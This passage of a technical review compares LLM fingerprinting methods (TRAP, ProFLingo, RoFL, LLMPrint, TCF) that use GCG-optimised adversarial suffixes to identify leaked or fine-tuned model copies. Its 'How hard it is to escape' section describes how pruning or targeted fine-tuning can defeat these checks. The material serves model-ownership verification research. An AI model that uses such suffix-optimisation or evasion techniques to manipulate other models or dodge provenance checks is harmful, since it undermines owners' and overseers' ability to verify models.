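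### How many digits to ask for

Each extra digit makes an accidental match ten times less likely but also makes the search harder. Four digits is a sensible compromise if the owner can send only one prompt, since all three models gave the target at least 95% of the time.

If the owner can send more than one prompt, several short targets are better than one long one. Suppose the owner sends two different three-digit prompts for Llama-2-7B-chat and requires both to hit. The reference model should pass $0.993^2 = 98.6\%$ of the time, and the chance of two accidental matches is one in a million. A single five-digit prompt is worse in both respects, with a 76.8% hit rate and a one in 100,000 chance of an accidental match. The two-prompt figures assume that the results are independent, which they would not be if, for example, the service's system prompt disrupted every suffix in the same way.

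### Comparison with perplexity

Gubri and colleagues compared TRAP with identification by perplexity, the best of the simpler methods they had tried. For the perplexity baseline, they used short stories, answers to biomedical questions and Wikipedia-style introductions. Both methods had to identify the reference model among ten models from a single reply.

The perplexity method produces a score, so the owner can balance missed matches against false ones by moving a threshold. TRAP produces only a hit or a miss, so the owner adjusts that balance by changing the number of digits in the target answer. TRAP had the better combination of true and false positive rates in every comparison except Vicuna-7B with three-digit targets, where perplexity did marginally better on Wikipedia-style text. That kind of text was the worst for recognising Llama-2-7B-chat, so an owner could not have relied on it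 in general.

TRAP also needs much less output than the perplexity method, which used texts of up to 512 tokens. Parameter Lab reports that TRAP uses 3 to 18 tokens per reply.

TRAP's advantage is smaller if computation and secrecy matter, because the perplexity method needs no search and its questions look like ordinary use. Limiting both methods to one reply may also favour TRAP. An owner could average the perplexity of hundreds of texts to reduce the noise, but Gubri and colleagues did not test this.

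### Two fine-tuned copies of one model

The experiment also provides evidence about fine-tuning, because two of the reference models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, are derived from Meta's original LLaMA-7B. The *Vicuna Model Card* states that the research group LMSYS made Vicuna v1.3, the version used for TRAP, by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online. *Guanaco Models Based on LLaMA*, the model card for Guanaco, describes Guanaco-7B as an *adapter*, a comparatively small set of extra weights trained on top of LLaMA-7B's original ones. Guanaco's training data was OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations with an assistant.

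Suffixes that Gubri and colleagues optimized for Vicuna-7B or Guanaco-7B rarely worked on the other model, even though the two share a base model. With targets of four or five digits, neither model ever gave the other's target answer in 1,000 replies for each combination of model and target length. With three digits, Vicuna-7B's suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B 4.0% of the time, well above the 0.1% expected by chance, while Guanaco-7B's suffixes never worked on Vicuna-7B.

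Even the 4.0% is not clear evidence of a common origin. Guanaco-7B also gave the target in 2.1% of replies to three-digit suffixes optimized for Llama-2-7B-chat, whose base model Meta had trained separately. Guanaco-7B may be more responsive to suffixes of any kind, or better at using hints.

So fine-tuning can make a suffix fail completely, even when it changes the model little in other respects. *QLoRA* (2023), the paper that introduced Guanaco, reports that the same fine-tuning raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 35.1% to 36.6%. However, comparing Vicuna with Guanaco is a harder test than the usual case, in which an owner optimizes a suffix on a base model and tries it on one fine-tuned copy. Vicuna and Guanaco were each fine-tuned separately from a common base, so two rounds of fine-tuning separate them. They also use different chat templates, which could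 account for some of the failures.

Hu and colleagues tried the more usual case with three-digit targets and models derived from Llama-3-8B. TRAP flagged 59.6% of the further-trained models and 79.2% of the quantized ones. But it also flagged 50.0% and 59.4% of the unrelated models in the same two tests, so many of the apparent successes may be false alarms. These false positive rates are hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which unrelated models gave the target in less than 1% of replies on average. The difference may come from how Hu and colleagues used a model's answers to decide whether to flag it. We can't tell from their figures how many of the derived models kept the target answers.

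This sensitivity is useful for an identity test because an owner checking whether a service runs a leaked file unchanged does not want a positive result from every model with the same ancestor. TRAP also distinguished models of different sizes from the same developer. When a suffix worked on the 7B version of Llama 2, Vicuna or Guanaco, the 13B version never gave the target answer. A hit therefore points to the exact reference model or something very close to it. A miss is harder to interpret because the service may be running a different model, a fine-tuned copy, or the reference model under a system prompt that disrupts the suffix.

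The search can still find suffixes that work on both fine-tuned copies if it optimizes for both. The joint suffixes for Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B worked more than 80% of the time on each, and none of the other eight models ever gave the target answer. An owner could test for both releases with one set of prompts, but a hit would not reveal which one the service was running.

It is unclear why the joint suffixes work. They may exploit something that both models inherited from LLaMA-7B, in which case they should also work on other models fine-tuned from it. Or they may combine a quirk of Vicuna with an unrelated quirk of Guanaco, in which case they should fail on a third model fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B. Gubri and colleagues did not test such a model, and the 13B models they did test come from a different LLaMA base. A lineage test needs suffixes that exploit inherited features, because it has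 to work on derived models the owner has never seen.

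## Recognising fine-tuned descendants with ProFLingo and RoFL

In a lineage test, the owner has to build prompts for models that may not exist yet. Someone may download the reference model, fine-tune it on data the owner never sees and offer the result through a chat service. GCG can measure the loss only on models the owner has, so a plain search may well produce prompts that depend on details later fine-tuning erases. This apparently happened when Gubri and colleagues tried suffixes optimised for Vicuna on Guanaco.

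ProFLingo and RoFL add search conditions that should favour prompts that exploit something derived models inherit. Both also assume that many prompts will still fail, so the owner sends a set of them and records the *hit rate*, the share of prompts to which the suspect model gives the target answer. A derived model can score far below the reference model and still be distinguished from unrelated models, as long as those score close to zero.

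### How ProFLingo builds and scores a prompt

Jin and colleagues build and use each prompt as follows:

1. Take a common-sense question and choose a false target answer. The full set has 50 such pairs. For the question of where the sun rises, the target is the north.
2. Put a string of 32 tokens in front of the question. The search may use only word fragments, never whole words.
3. Rule out any string that contains the target's keyword, in this case "north".
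4. Search for the string that makes the false answer most probable under two prompt templates at once.
5. Send the prompt to the suspect model. A person reads the reply and judges whether it gives the target answer.

Let $q$ be the question, $t$ the target answer, $x$ the string, and $s_1(x,q)$ and $s_2(x,q)$ the complete inputs under the two templates. The search then looks for

$$\min_x \; \big[-\log p(t \mid s_1(x,q)) - \log p(t \mid s_2(x,q))\big]$$

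subject to three constraints: every token of $x$ is a word fragment, the text of $x$ does not contain the keyword, and turning the prompt into text and back gives the same tokens.

Minimising the sum of the two losses favours strings that work reasonably well under both templates. Suppose one string gives the target answer 90% of the time under the first template and 1% under the second. Its total loss is 0.11 + 4.61 = 4.72. A string that works half the time under each has a lower total loss, 1.39. This helps because the owner doesn't know which template the suspect service uses, and a string that depends on the wording of one template would probably fail under another.

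Like TRAP's number filter, the first two constraints are meant to keep the string from revealing the answer to other models. A prefix made of whole words could become an instruction to answer wrongly, which any capable model might follow. The keyword ban is simpler than TRAP's list of 445 number words because each prompt has only one word to exclude. Fragments could still hint at the answer by spelling a related word or the keyword in another language.

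ProFLingo needs a human judge because the replies are sentences. "The sun rises in the north" is a hit and "The sun rises in the east, not the north" is a miss, but a keyword search would count both. Reading 50 replies for one suspect model is little work. However, the reader has some room for judgement and the original model's owner has an interest in the result, so a neutral reader would be preferable in a dispute.

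### Hit rates on published derivatives

Jin and colleagues tried the prompts on models that other people had fine-tuned and published. On eight models derived from Llama-2-7B, between 9 and 29 of the 50 prompts worked (18% to 58%). On eight models derived from Mistral-7B-v0.1, the hit rates ranged from 14% to 32%. Most of the prompts had therefore stopped working on most of the models, and even the highest Mistral score was lower than many of us would expect of a recognisable copy.

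Small sets of prompts also make each measured hit rate imprecise. If a model gives the target answer to 9 of 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying hit rate runs from about 10% to 31%. The lower end is close to the rate an unrelated model might reach by chance. This overlap probably helps explain ProFLingo's imperfect AUC in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

The original developer's own chat version scored lowest in each group, with 18% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 14% for Mistral's instruction-tuned model. The RoFL paper reports the same pattern in a test of ten ProFLingo-style prompts on nine Llama 2 derivatives. Llama-2-7B-chat gave the target answer to two of the ten, fewer than any other derivative.

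The most likely explanation is the amount of training. Outsiders often want to add a language or a skill cheaply, while a developer's chat version may go through several stages of training on large private data sets. The type of training could also matter, because developers train chat models to give accurate answers, which directly counteracts a prompt designed to elicit a false statement.

Training on human preferences doesn't by itself remove the fingerprint, however. RoFL's developers tested three Llama 2 models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The models gave the target answer to 30%, 40% and 100% of the ProFLingo-style prompts. *SRAF* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025), a paper on a newer lineage method, reports a hit rate of 28% on a DPO model and 100% on one trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The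 models that scored 100% may have changed very little during training. *SRAF* also reports 100% for a PPO reward model, which would normally output a score rather than text, so its PPO results are hard to interpret.

If the prompts score low on the developer's own chat version, the developer can easily run another search to build a second set, because they have that version's weights. The low score is more worrying for what it suggests about outsiders' copies. The prompts may also score low on a copy that an outsider has trained as heavily, and the developer can't run a search on that model.

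### How quickly fine-tuning weakens the prompts

To measure the decline directly, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a model themselves and tested it during training. They used QLoRA, which stores the original weights at 4-bit precision, leaves them unchanged and trains an adapter on top. They trained it on 240,000 samples from OpenHermes, a public collection of instructions and answers.

The hit rate started at 96% and fell to 62% after only 800 samples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 samples, and the rate never dropped below 24%. Those first 800 samples, 0.3% of the data, disabled 17 of the 48 working prompts, and the rest of the data disabled at most 19 more.

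This shape may arise because the model learns the format and tone of the new answers almost immediately. Some prompts probably worked by a narrow margin, so a small change in how the model begins a reply is enough to break them. The prompts that still work have a wider margin or depend on something the new data barely changes.

The rate of decline also depends on how the operator trains the model. *CTCC* (2025), which introduces a backdoor method and uses ProFLingo as a baseline, reports hit rates after fine-tuning on three other data sets. The training used LoRA, which also trains an adapter but does not require 4-bit weights.

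| Data set | Samples | Passes through the data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 100% | 92% |
| ShareGPT | 6,000 | 2 | 74% | 66% |
| Dolly | 15,000 | 2 | 74% | 77% |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 1 | 100% | 65% |

The largest data set did not weaken the Llama 2 prompts, but it weakened the Mistral prompts as much as the smallest set did. All six rates are higher than the 62% that Jin and colleagues measured after 800 samples. Part of the difference could come from the learning rate, the template or the content of the data. The scoring also differs, since *CTCC* counts only exact matches with the expected output as hits, but a stricter rule should have lowered the rates. The number of training samples is therefore a poor predictor of how many prompts will survive.

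### How hard it is to escape

Jin and colleagues' curve supports the claim that an operator who fine-tunes a copy for ordinary reasons, with an adapter and a few hundred thousand samples, will probably leave enough prompts working to be noticed. This is narrower than their own claim that escaping detection by fine-tuning would be "exceedingly challenging". In the tests by RoFL's developers, no unrelated model gave the target answer to more than one of the ten ProFLingo-style prompts, so a model that gave it for 24% of a set of 50 would still be suspicious.

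But 24% is the lowest score from one training run, and published models have scored lower. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 18% and Mistral's chat version 14%, though neither developer was trying to evade detection. Wang and colleagues measured 20% on the code model CodeLlama-7B and 14% on the mathematics model Llemma-7B. An operator trying to evade detection could also train on questions with nonsense prefixes, paired with correct answers. The OpenHermes run did not include such pairs, which might lower the score much faster than general-purpose data.

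An operator can also lower the hit rate by *pruning* the model, which means removing its less important weights to make it smaller. In the *CTCC* tests, pruning 10% of Llama-2-7B with a method that uses gradients to estimate which weights matter least cut ProFLingo's hit rate from 100% to 2%. The model's perplexity on a standard collection of English text rose from 48.4 to 53.3, a modest loss of quality. Removing 10% at random harmed the model more, raising perplexity to 56.6, but left a hit rate of 32%.

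That result casts doubt on "exceedingly challenging" as a general description. It comes from one model and one set of prompts, but Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own prompts. When they optimized strings on Llama-2-7B alone, gradient-based pruning of 5% cut the hit rate from 78% to 14%.

Other common changes are less destructive. In the *CTCC* tests, ProFLingo's prompts worked as well at 8-bit precision as before. At 4-bit precision, the hit rate was 90% on Llama-2-7B and 73% on Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the Llama 2 model was merged with WizardMath-7B, a Llama 2 derivative, the hit rate fell gradually as the original's share shrank. ProFLingo generally outlasted the two older backdoor methods in the comparison.

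### How RoFL uses examples of fine-tuning

RoFL takes a more direct approach. Its developers fine-tune some copies of the reference model themselves and require the string to work on those too. These copies stand in for the unknown derived models that the owner will later want to recognise. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random string of rare tokens.
2. Give it to the reference model and keep the model's own reply as the target answer. In the published implementation, the target is nine tokens long.
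3. Fine-tune one or two copies of the reference model on different data sets.
4. Use GCG to adjust the string until the reference model and the stand-ins all give the target answer under several system prompts.
5. Try the string on unrelated models and discard it if any of them gives the same answer.

With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of models and $S$ as the set of system prompts and templates, the fourth step minimizes

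$$\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \sum_{s \in S} -\log p_M(t \mid s(x))$$

This is ProFLingo's objective with a second sum, over models, and without a question.

The second step makes the search much easier. Cherepanova and Zou found that GCG works less well on long targets, and nine arbitrary tokens are a fairly long target. If the target is the reference model's own reply, that model already produces it, and the search only has to get the same reply from the stand-ins and under the other system prompts. However, a model's reply to gibberish may be quite generic, such as an apology for not understanding, which many models would give. Step 5 is meant to catch such targets.

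Rare tokens should help the string survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning data is mostly ordinary text, so training changes the model's behaviour most on such text and is unlikely to change its reply to a string it would never normally receive. However, rare tokens also make the prompts easy for a perplexity filter to detect. RoFL's developers also object to ProFLingo's fixed list of questions, because an operator could guess the questions and prepare for them but could not guess random strings.

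### RoFL's results by type of change

The main test used four reference models. RoFL's developers fully fine-tuned each on five data sets separately, with three passes through the data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and so tends to be harsher than training an adapter. The table gives the average hit rate on the five fine-tuned copies:

| Models used in the search | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
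|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model only | 94% | 84% | 76% | 100% |
| With one stand-in | 96% | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| With two stand-ins | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

These averages cover only the fine-tuned copies. Some of the published averages differ slightly because they seem to count the unmodified model as a sixth case. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, prompts built with two stand-ins worked every time on all four models.

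The baselines did much worse. Strings from plain GCG worked 23% to 63% of the time after full fine-tuning, but they were weak even before it, with only 25% producing their target on the unmodified Llama 2 7B. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of target and the length of the search more than the effect of fine-tuning. The stronger baseline, a backdoor method called Instructional Fingerprinting, worked 100% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% to 68% of the time afterwards.

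The test also favoured the stand-ins more than a real case would, because RoFL's developers chose them at random from the same five fine-tuning tasks. Up to two of the five copies in the last row may therefore resemble models the search had already used. Each average also uses at most ten prompts per model.

In a second experiment, RoFL's developers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three data sets in succession and tested it after each round. The stand-ins came from other data sets, so this experiment avoids the overlap.

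| Stage | Plain GCG | RoFL, reference model only | RoFL, with one or two stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| After ShareGPT | 20% | 88% | 100% |
| After Natural Instructions | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| After Dolly | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |

This is good evidence that a string can carry over to models that were not used in the search. TRAP's joint suffixes for Vicuna and Guanaco may have worked by combining separate quirks of the two models, but RoFL's jointly optimized strings evidently exploit something that comes from the reference model, at least when a single laboratory does all the fine-tuning in much the same way.

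Results are weaker on models published by other people. RoFL's developers tested nine Llama 2 7B derivatives from Hugging Face with each publisher's recommended prompt template. If a model sampled its replies, they sent each prompt five times and counted a hit if any reply matched the target answer.

| Derived model | ProFLingo-style prompts | RoFL, reference model only | RoFL, one stand-in | RoFL, two stand-ins |
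|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Chinese chat model | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| ELYZA (Japanese) | 50% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Spanish instruction model | 30% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Meditron (medicine) | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Orca 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| DPO v0.1 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| DPO Full | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
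| Average | 44% | 18% | 36% | 60% |

Without stand-ins, RoFL's strings failed completely on five of the nine models. Rare tokens alone evidently don't protect a string against the kind of fine-tuning people do in practice, even though the same approach scored 94% on the developers' own copies. RoFL averaged less than the ProFLingo-style prompts with one stand-in and more with two, though Meditron remained an exception.

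The gap between 100% on home-made copies and 60% on published ones is probably the best available estimate of how much a laboratory test overstates the method's performance. Developers of published models changed the template, the language and the length of training as well as the training data. The numbers in this table are coarse, though. The ProFLingo-style set had ten prompts, and the RoFL scores all fall on multiples of 20%, as they would if each set had only five.

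RoFL was less robust to quantization than to fine-tuning. Hit rates stayed high at 8-bit precision but fell sharply at 4-bit. RoFL's developers play this down because the model's MMLU score also fell, and they argue that such a copy has lost much of its economic value. Owners have reason to be wary of that argument, since people run 4-bit models because they fit on cheap hardware, and a somewhat less capable copy can still be worth stealing. The leaked Mistral file, for example, was a quantized copy.

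### More templates or more stand-ins

ProFLingo varies the text around the string, on the assumption that this also makes the string robust to changes in the weights. RoFL adds examples of changed weights, along with varied system prompts. Comparing their published results can't show which idea matters more, because the two methods also differ in their targets, tokens and questions.

Wang and colleagues tested the ideas separately by adding each to ProFLingo. They kept its questions and search, and included either further chat templates or a second model derived from Llama-2-7B. They then measured hit rates on derived models:

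| Derived model | ProFLingo | With added templates | With a stand-in | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 52% | 70% | 68% | 84% |
| WizardMath | 42% | 52% | 54% | 76% |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 28% | 38% | 42% | 72% |
| DPO v0.1 | 28% | 48% | 42% | 82% |
| Llama 2 Finance | 24% | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| CodeLlama | 20% | 26% | 28% | 44% |
| Llemma | 14% | 16% | 18% | 28% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 41% | 62% |

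Each addition raised the average by about 10 percentage points, and together they doubled it. Surprisingly, templates help even on models whose weights have changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a string that works under several templates has to act on how the model understands the question, and that derived models inherit this understanding. A simpler possibility is that a string that has to work in several contexts needs a wider margin in each, which helps against any disturbance, whether from the template or the weights.

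The last column probably overstates the benefit of combining the two. In their main experiments on Llama 2, Wang and colleagues averaged the single-addition results over several choices of template or stand-in, but the combined result uses only the choice that did best. If they did the same for the ProFLingo extension, its combined result comes from the best choice, while the two single-addition results are averages.

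Wang and colleagues' experiments on newer models are cleaner because they test the same templates and the same stand-in both separately and together. The templates are their own prompts, which hide the optimized tokens in a table, and the stand-in is a pruned copy of the reference model.

| Models used in the search | Qwen2.5-14B Coder | Qwen2.5-14B Math | Ministral-3-8B Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
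| Reference model only | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| With a second template | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| With a pruned stand-in | 42% | 46% | 40% |
| With both | 62% | 68% | 68% |

Here the stand-in helped about twice as much as varying the template, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, varying the template did slightly better than the stand-in on the two derived models that the search had not used. An owner who has the resources for both should use both. An owner who can run only the reference model still gets a good part of the benefit by varying the template.

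The choice of stand-in matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues used a finance model, the strings worked on that model 94% of the time but on CodeLlama only 4% of the time. When they used a code model, the strings worked on it 80% of the time but did poorly on the finance model. In both cases the search had apparently found strings that suited the reference model and one particular copy. The TRAP experiments did not rule out this danger, which may also explain why RoFL needed a second stand-in before it worked on the Spanish model or Orca 2.

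WizardMath-7B was one of the least useful stand-ins, even though its weights are almost identical to those of Llama-2-7B by the similarity measure that Wang and colleagues used. Strings optimized with it worked less than 10% of the time on average across fine-tuned models. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 2.7 billion parameters was much less similar to the original, but strings optimized with it worked about 22% of the time. A pruned model lacks much of the original's fine detail, so a string that works on both has to rely on coarser features. Wang and colleagues offer a similar guess but say they have no formal explanation.

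Adding models and templates also slows the search, which has to score every candidate swap under each combination. Two models and two templates take roughly four times as much computation as one of each. The prompts also become slightly less specific. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the average hit rate on unrelated models rose from 0.3% to 3.5%.

No combination worked against every kind of change. With a pruned stand-in and two templates, the hit rate after 5% gradient-based pruning rose from 14% to 72%, but after 10% pruning it was only 14%. Removing whole groups of weights by their size reduced the hit rate to zero for almost every set of prompts. The prompts worked on a heavily compressed model only when the search had included that same model, which isn't possible for an owner testing an unknown service.

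## Limiting the answer to a few options with LLMPrint and TCF

When a model answers in free text, it can be hard to decide whether the answer matches the target, and small changes in wording can break an exact match. A fine-tuned copy may still give ProFLingo's false answer but phrase it so differently that a person has to judge whether it counts. RoFL avoids that judgement by requiring an exact match, but its targets are nine tokens long, and a single changed token makes the match fail. If each token had a 90% chance of staying the same after fine-tuning, the whole target would appear only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of the time. Random sampling can also change a token, even when the weights haven't changed.

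*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) contrasts language models with the classifiers studied in older work, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Two classifiers can be compared by checking whether they give the same label. LLMPrint and TCF make language models easier to compare in a similar way, by considering only a few possible answers. LLMPrint checks which of two words a model prefers as the first word of its reply, and TCF asks a multiple-choice question and reads one letter.

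A short list of options also makes accidental matches common. A random guess matches TRAP's four-digit target once in 10,000 attempts, but it matches half of LLMPrint's choices and a quarter of TCF's. A single match is therefore weak evidence, so both methods use the match rate over a set of prompts. Over 300 independent two-option guesses, the match rate has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so even a 60% match rate would be very unlikely by chance.

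### LLMPrint: a preference between two words

Every LLMPrint prompt begins with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by a 20-token suffix. For each prompt, Hu and colleagues pick one of 20 categories, such as animals or fruits, and randomly draw two single-token words from it, for example "cat" and "dog". The owner then uses GCG to optimize the suffix to make the reference model slightly more likely to begin its reply with "cat" than with "dog". The full set has 300 prompts.

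Taking both words from one category means the search starts with two words of reasonably similar probability. When Hu and colleagues instead drew pairs from the whole vocabulary, they detected 80.0% of further-trained Llama-3-8B models, down from 95.6%. In such pairs, one word is often so much more probable than the other that no suffix can balance them.

A model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by 1, that token is about 2.7 times as probable. Let $z^+$ be the logit of the word the search favours, $z^-$ the logit of the other word, and $d = z^+ - z^-$ the margin between them. The part of the loss meant to make the prompt specific to the reference model is

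$$\mathcal{L}_u = -\log \sigma(d) + \alpha\,|d|, \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $\sigma(d)$ is the chance of the favoured word if the model had to choose one of the two. The first term falls as the preference grows, while the second penalises a large margin in either direction. With the default setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, they add up as follows:

| Margin $d$ | Chance of the favoured word | First term | Second term | Total |
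|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The total is lowest when the two words are equally probable. It rises steeply if the wrong word is more probable and only slowly if the right one is, so the search tends to end with the two probabilities close together. A smaller $\alpha$ allows a wider margin. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the minimum is at $d = 2.2$, where the right word is nine times as probable as the wrong one.

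Hu and colleagues want prompts on which the reference model only narrowly prefers one word to the other. Such prompts lie near the boundary where the model switches between the two words, and the exact position of that boundary depends on fine details of the weights. An unrelated model has a different boundary, so its choice on these prompts should be nearly arbitrary. A large margin is more likely to come from something that would sway any model, such as a suffix that mentions kittens. The experiments fit this account. Very small values of $\alpha$ raised the false positive rate, and very large ones reduced the number of derived models detected. When the search promoted a single word without comparing it to a second, the test flagged 98.9% of the derived models but also 86.3% of the unrelated ones.

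### Keeping other words out

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use the fragility of near-ties to detect when a provider has altered a model even slightly. They look for prompts whose two most likely first tokens are nearly tied, and query the service at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. If only these two tokens compete, the first is sampled with probability $\sigma(d/T)$, where $d$ is its margin over the second in logits and $T$ is the temperature. With $T = 0.1$, a shift in the margin from 0 to 0.2 raises that probability from 50% to 88%, whereas a shift from 3 to 3.2 has no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of a tied prompt to almost any small change in the weights grows without limit, while that of an untied prompt vanishes.

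For a lineage test, such sensitivity is a drawback. LLMPrint can afford to lose many individual preferences because it has 300 of them, but it also needs the two words to remain the main candidates. The loss therefore has a part for robustness:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \max\Big(0,\; \log \sum_{k \neq +,-} e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

The sum covers every token outside the pair. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is zero once the favoured word is at least as probable as all those tokens combined. When $\mathcal{L}_r$ is zero and the pair is nearly tied, each word has at least about a third of the total probability. The search minimizes $\mathcal{L}_u + \beta \mathcal{L}_r$, with $\beta = 1$ by default.

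Without $\mathcal{L}_r$, "cat" and "dog" could each have a probability of one in a million. Fine-tuning could then easily change their order, and a tester who sees only text would never see either word. When Hu and colleagues instead used a loss designed for classifiers, which lacks this term, they detected none of the derived models. $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps other words from overtaking the pair but does little to stop the two words from switching order.

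### From replies to a string of bits

After the search, the owner writes down a 1 for each prompt on which the reference model prefers the favoured word and a 0 for each on which it prefers the other. A prompt is therefore usable even if the search ended slightly on the wrong side. The owner then obtains a similar string of bits $\hat b$ from the suspect model and calculates the share that agree:

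$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat b_j = b_j]$$

Hu and colleagues flag a model if its agreement exceeds a threshold calculated from the scores of 13 unrelated models.

If the service returns token probabilities, one query per prompt is enough. If it returns only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and counts which of the two words comes first more often. Suppose the suspect model begins 40% of its replies with "cat" and 30% with "dog". A hundred replies give the right bit about 90% of the time, but ten give it only about 70% of the time. Because the margins are small, examining one suspect model from text alone takes 30,000 queries. On the same graphics card, verification took 28 minutes from text and 14 seconds from probabilities.

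With 200 replies per prompt, the false positive rate for Llama-3-8B rose to 9.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a greater chance of spurious agreement. This explanation is hard to follow, because more replies bring the counts closer to the true probabilities, which should make the bits more accurate. The tests that used those probabilities had no false positives for this model.

The published rule also handles ties poorly. It records a 1 when both words appear equally often, even if neither appears in any of the 100 replies. A model that doesn't follow the instruction could match the reference model by default on most prompts. Treating such prompts as mismatches would be safer, and the code may already do so. Hu and colleagues report an average distance from the reference string of 0.40 for derived models and 0.86 for unrelated ones. If these are shares of differing bits, the unrelated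 models differ far more often than the 50% that arbitrary choices would produce.

### LLMPrint on nearly 700 modified models

The main test used models that other people had published on Hugging Face, derived from five reference models. A separate test added two larger reference models and their derivatives. The table shows the text-only results as shares of models flagged, whereas the hit rates for ProFLingo and RoFL are shares of prompts that worked.

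| Reference model | Further-trained models detected | False positives | Quantized models detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 89.3% | 0% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96.1% | 0% | 88.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 86.7% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.6% | 0% | 89.7% | 0% |
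| Phi-4-14B | 90.1% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

For five of the seven reference models, LLMPrint misses more quantized models than further-trained ones, even though quantization is usually the milder change. Noise in the counts partly explains this. With token probabilities, LLMPrint detected 95.7% of the quantized Qwen3-8B models, almost the same as its rate for further-trained ones. With only text, it detected about 10 fewer of the 69 quantized models. For Llama-3-8B, the gap remained even with probabilities, but there were only 24 quantized models, so each accounts for about 4 percentage points.

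The false positive rates are less impressive than the number of models suggests. In the main test, the unrelated models for each reference model were all derived from the other four reference models, so the tests repeatedly compared a few lineages rather than hundreds of independent ones.

Hu and colleagues also found that many of the derived models they missed had lost general ability. They compared each missed model with its reference model on three standard benchmarks and took the largest drop. In the text-only test, this drop averaged 21.9 percentage points for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 8.8 for Qwen3-8B, 7.6 for Llama-3-8B, 7.2 for SmolLM2-135M and 5.8 for the DeepSeek model. They conclude that the misses reflect damage to the models, not a weakness in the fingerprint.

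That conclusion is best supported for Mistral. Taking the worst of three scores exaggerates the typical loss. They also do not give the corresponding figure for the models they detected, which may have lost ability too. A model trained for a narrow purpose can do worse on general tests and still be commercially valuable, so an owner would want to detect it.

LLMPrint did much worse when Zhang and colleagues ran it in a reduced configuration as a baseline for their own method. Over 770 pairs of models, its AUC was 0.516, close to guessing, whereas Hu and colleagues had measured text-only AUCs of 0.943 to 0.994. Its AUC was lowest, at 0.428, when the reference model was a base model that took raw text, while most of the suspect models received the same prompts inside a chat template. With chat models as references, the AUC was 0.615. The reduced configuration may account for some of the gap,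 but the pattern suggests that a change of template can disrupt these preferences.

That would not be surprising, because the first token of a reply depends heavily on the text around the question. *PROMPRINT* (2026) uses this dependence to identify system prompts. Its optimized queries produced a chosen first token with a probability above 74% under one system prompt and below 2.2% on average under others. An owner who uses LLMPrint should therefore measure the reference model's preferences under several templates and keep the prompts for which those preferences stay the same.

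### TCF: changing the answer to a multiple-choice question

TCF (Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting) uses questions from MMLU with four options, A to D. Wu and colleagues build each set of prompts as follows:

1. Ask the reference model an ordinary question and record its answer and the probability of each letter.
2. Choose the least probable letter as the target. If even that letter is too probable, discard the question.
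3. Put 20 tokens in front of the question and optimize them with GCG until the target is probable enough, then stop.
4. Recalculate the probabilities as the test will measure them, from the letter in the finished reply, and discard prompts that no longer qualify. As an optional check, send each prompt repeatedly and require the target in at least 80% to 95% of the replies.
5. Select 20 prompts, five each from chemistry, engineering, health and physics, with a mix of target letters.

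Each prompt ends with an instruction to answer with one capital letter. A program extracts the letter and counts an unclear reply as a miss, so nobody has to interpret a sentence.

The second step prevents the owner from choosing an answer that the reference model would have given anyway, but it does not ensure that the answer is wrong. If the reference model is confidently mistaken, its least probable letter may be the correct one, and a better model will choose it even without the prefix. The published procedure does not rule this out, but an owner could do so by using only questions that the reference model answers correctly.

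### How large the margin has to be

For TCF, the margin measures how far the prefix moves the reference model. Let $q$ be the probability that model $M$ answers prompt $p$ with the target letter $t$. The *log-odds* of the target are

$$L_M(p,t) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

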